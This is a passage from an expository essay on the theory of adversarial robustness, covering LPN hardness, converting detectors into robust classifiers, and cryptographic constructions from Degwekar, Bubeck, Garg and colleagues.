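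The parity bits from m samples form a codeword of a random linear code, with a share r of its bits wrong. Without errors, Gaussian elimination finds s from slightly more than n samples. With errors, one can pick n samples and solve for s, but this works only if all n are correct. If n is 1,000 and one sample in a thousand is wrong, the chance of that is 37%. If one in ten is wrong, the chance is about 2 × 10^−46.

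Better methods exist, but they are also far too slow. Degwekar and colleagues list one that takes about 2^(n/log n) time, up to a constant factor in the exponent, and needs about as many samples. Another needs only polynomially many samples but takes about 2^(n/log log n) time. The LPN assumption is that no polynomial-time method exists.

Under the assumption, no fast classifier is robust to an attacker who flips a random 10% of the bits, because no fast program can tell a damaged codeword from a random string. Flipping every bit of a random string gives another random string, so the same is true of a damaged opposite. A fast classifier therefore outputs "class 0" about equally often for both classes and is right only about half the time.

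Degwekar and colleagues also use a stronger assumption, LPN with preprocessing. A program may first run for any length of time on the matrix A and produce a summary of polynomial length. The assumption is that no fast program can then use this summary to tell damaged codewords from random strings. If this holds, no fast robust classifier for the task exists, however long someone spends looking for one. A 1990 result that decoding is NP-hard even with preprocessing gives the assumption some support, but that result is about the hardest codes rather than random ones.

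### Why no fast method can work for every detector

If the hardness assumption holds, no fast method can turn every fast detector into a fast classifier at half the radius. Applied to the parity-check detector, such a method would produce a fast classifier that is correct after any change to up to 14.5% of the bits. That classifier would also be correct when an attacker flips a random 10% of the bits, which contradicts the assumption. This conclusion follows from combining the results of Tramèr with those of Degwekar and colleagues, though neither draws it.

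Ordinary LPN is enough for this argument if the conversion is fast, because anyone who knows A can quickly compute the parity checks. LPN with preprocessing also rules out a conversion that takes unlimited time to analyze the detector, as long as the classifier it produces has to be fast.

In the formal theorem of Degwekar and colleagues, the attacker flips just under 25% of the bits. That is too many for this argument, because the attacker can then move a codeword to a string halfway between the two classes, where even a slow classifier has to guess. Their informal overview uses 10%, and the assumption they state covers any constant noise level.

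Any method that only runs the detector on chosen inputs, as Tramèr's construction does, must be slow even if the LPN assumption is false. Suppose the accepted strings are 1,000 bits long and chosen at random instead of forming a linear code, and an attacker flips 100 random bits of one of them. About 6 × 10^139 strings differ from the result in exactly 100 positions, and any of them could be the original. When the detector rejects one of these candidates, that doesn't help the classifier choose among the rest, so it has to try a large share of them before it can do better than guess. The LPN assumption is needed only to rule out fast methods that also use the detector's internals, such as its parity checks.

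None of this rules out a fast way to convert particular detectors into robust classifiers. Majority voting quickly corrects errors in the repetition code, and engineers generally choose codes whose structure makes decoding fast. A method for image detectors might likewise use some property of photographs or neural networks.

Nobody has proved that LPN is hard, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Cryptographers still relied on the assumption that LPN is hard in 2026. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) and *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) both study how well that assumption can be supported.

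Degwekar and colleagues also give a lattice version of the task, which replaces bits with whole numbers up to some limit. The security of this version is now less certain. In November 2026, NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* reported a new theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which three independent researchers had confirmed. The attack may never be usable in practice. According to Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI*, it solves a lattice problem related to two forms of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. LPN is a related but separate problem.

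### A fast classifier that nobody can find

In another version of the code task, a fast robust classifier exists, but no fast learner can find it. The designer secretly picks n short parity checks and mixes them into a longer list of checks that looks random. The codewords are the strings that pass every check on the list.

In an example with n = 10,000, strings have 80,000 bits. Each short check covers 31 positions, and no position belongs to more than 31 short checks. If an attacker flips 100 bits of a codeword, at most 3,100 of the 10,000 short checks fail. The codeword's opposite, which has every bit flipped, fails every short check because 31 is odd, so at least 6,900 still fail after an attacker flips 100 of its bits. Anyone who knows the short checks can therefore classify a damaged string by counting how many fail.

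A learner can still recover the code from clean examples and build the parity-check detector. Turning one class into the other requires reversing all 10,000 short checks. Each flip reverses at most 31 of them, so this takes at least 323 flips, and the detector withstands 322. But the learner can't find the short checks if LPN is hard at a noise level of about 1/√n, the level cryptographers use to build public-key encryption. This is a stronger assumption than in the first version because the noise level is lower.

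A year earlier, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) had described a similar task in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. It uses a generator that turns a short random seed into a long string that looks random to any fast program. Class 0 consists of the generator's outputs and class 1 of truly random strings. An extra bit at the front equals the label, so clean inputs are easy to classify, but an attacker can change that bit.

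The generator repeatedly squares a number modulo N, the product of two large primes, and outputs one bit at each step and the full number at the end. Someone who knows the two primes can run the calculation backwards from that last number by taking square roots, and check every bit. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that knowing the primes makes it possible to build a fast classifier that withstands changes to a constant fraction of the bits.

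Degwekar and colleagues point out that this works only if the string is intact. If an attacker may flip up to c bits of an n-bit string, the classifier has to try every way of undoing them, which takes about n^c attempts. That is polynomial for any fixed c but quickly becomes impractical as c grows. For 10,000 bits, there are about 1.7 × 10^11 ways to flip three bits and 3 × 10^33 ways to flip ten. It is an old open question in number theory whether the primes help at all once the last number is missing. Protecting the important data with an error-correcting code repairs the construction.

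The option to reject does not help in the task of Bubeck and colleagues. A detector has to accept clean random strings as class 1. If an attacker changes the front bit of a generator output, no fast program that lacks the primes can distinguish the result from such a string, so the detector accepts it as class 1 too. The security of the generator therefore rules out a fast, learnable detector without Theorem 4.

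The same is true of a task in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025). Each input contains a public key, a bit and an encryption of that bit. The encrypted bit is the correct label. Changing the unencrypted bit fools every fast classifier, and no fast detector can detect the change without breaking the encryption. In the code task, by contrast, anyone can quickly check whether a string is an undamaged member of either class.

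### Failures that exist but cannot be found

Tramèr's definition requires a detector to withstand every altered input within the radius, including ones that no attacker could find. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, count only the failures that a polynomial-time attacker can find. Under their definition, a detector can be robust even if it fails on many inputs within the radius.

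Garg and colleagues' example uses digital signatures. A secret signing key produces a short signature for a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public verification key. Without the signing key, producing a valid signature for a new message is infeasible. To build the example, they take any classification task and attach a signature and its verification key to each clean input. Every input has its own pair of keys, so the learner needs no further information. An error-correcting code protects the verification key.

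The detector recovers the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it outputs an ordinary classifier's label for the input. Otherwise, it rejects the input. Changing only the input makes the signature invalid, and changing only the signature doesn't affect the label. Substituting another key takes more flips than the radius allows. To change the label without being rejected, an attacker would therefore have to forge a signature for an altered input.

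Such forgeries exist. If signatures have 256 bits, an attacker with unlimited time could try all 2^256 until one is valid for the altered input. The attack then needs at most 256 flips beyond those that fool the ordinary classifier. By Tramèr's definition, the detector is therefore hardly more robust than the classifier inside it, and Theorem 4 guarantees almost nothing. The exhaustive search in the theorem's construction would find the forgeries and might copy a wrong label from one of them.

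Theorem 4 would be false if its definitions counted only feasible attacks. Suppose the input is a single bit that is also its own label, and it comes with a 256-bit signature and a key that remains readable after 1,000 flips. The detector withstands every feasible attack of up to 1,000 flips. But an attacker can set the input bit and the whole signature to zero with at most 257 flips, leaving only the key, which reveals nothing about the label. No classifier can do better than guessing, even with unlimited time. Against feasible attackers, the option to reject can therefore increase the number of flips a defense withstands by far more than a factor of two.

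This adds a third possibility to the two Tramèr considers, a breakthrough or an error. A detector's reported results might be accurate for every feasible attack without implying a better classifier. However, the detectors in his audit check for statistical traces, not signatures, and attackers found failures in many of them. Ordinary photographs also have no signatures. A camera could add them, but the detector would then reject a picture after any change to the signed data, even a harmless one.

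Computational limits on the attacker can also help a classifier that never rejects. In a second construction by Garg and colleagues, inputs with label 1 carry n copies of a valid signature, and inputs with label 0 carry n copies of an invalid one. The classifier outputs 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker would have to damage all n copies to change the output from 1 to 0, which takes too many flips, and would have to forge a signature to change it from 0 to 1. An attacker with unlimited time can forge one, which raises the classifier's robust error to 50%, but the error is almost zero against computationally limited attackers.

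### Whether natural tasks could be like this

In two papers from 2018, Bubeck and colleagues set out five situations that could explain why a task has no good robust classifier yet, and Degwekar and colleagues adopt the list:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Robust classifiers exist, but all of them are too slow to run.
3. Fast ones exist, but learning one takes too many examples.
4. Fast ones exist and the examples are sufficient, but finding one takes too long.
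5. A fast learning method exists, but nobody has discovered it.

The code task with 10% noise is in the second situation, and the version with hidden short checks is in the fourth. Degwekar and colleagues suspect that natural tasks with robust classifiers are in the fifth, because hard tasks of the other kinds would yield cryptography.

Suppose a robust classifier exists for a task with two classes, but a fast attacker can alter the inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier does much better than chance. The altered inputs of the two classes then form two collections that differ, since the robust classifier can tell them apart, but that no fast program can distinguish. By a standard theorem, any two such collections that a computer can generate yield a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. One-way functions are enough to build secret-key encryption and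 digital signatures. With some further conditions, the task also yields a weak form of public-key encryption.

Cryptographers have to design such functions carefully, and Degwekar and colleagues would find it "very surprising" if image classification gave rise to them. By Theorem 4, a robust detector for photographs would give a slow robust classifier at half the detector's radius. If they are right about images, a fast one could probably be found too, though perhaps by a new training method that doesn't use the detector.

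One gap in the argument is that it requires a single attacker whose altered inputs defeat every efficiently learned classifier, whereas real attackers usually tailor their changes to one model. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether a task still yields cryptography when each classifier must be attacked separately.

Their formal theorem also assumes an extreme gap. With two equally likely classes, the robust classifier has to be right on at least 90% of inputs under attack, while every efficiently learned one is right on at most 60%. Image classification looks different, since the best CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's collection correctly labels 75.28% of attacked images, and guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The last 15 or 20 points may be very hard to gain, but that difficulty might not yield any cryptography.

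Polynomial time is also a crude measure of practical difficulty, as Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge. CIFAR-10 images all have the same size, so a training method that takes a thousand years on them might still count as polynomial-time.

The link to cryptography is weaker when adversarial examples exist but can't feasibly be found. Garg and colleagues prove that if attackers with unlimited time do noticeably better than efficient ones, then some NP problems are hard on typical instances as well as the worst ones. The proof trains a classifier, draws a test input and writes a logical formula whose solutions are the adversarial examples near that input. Some of these formulas have solutions that no fast program can find, and combining many formulas makes such cases typical. This doesn't directly give a one-way function, because whoever generates the formula doesn't know a solution to it,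 while computing a one-way function starts from a known input. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a task with this gap between attackers must yield one-way functions.

They also leave open whether image classifiers can benefit from an attacker's limited computing power. An earlier result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody rules out this benefit for tasks where the parts of an input are statistically independent and distance is the number of changed parts. In these tasks, a polynomial-time attacker can find adversarial examples that change only a small share of the input. The result does not apply to images, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.
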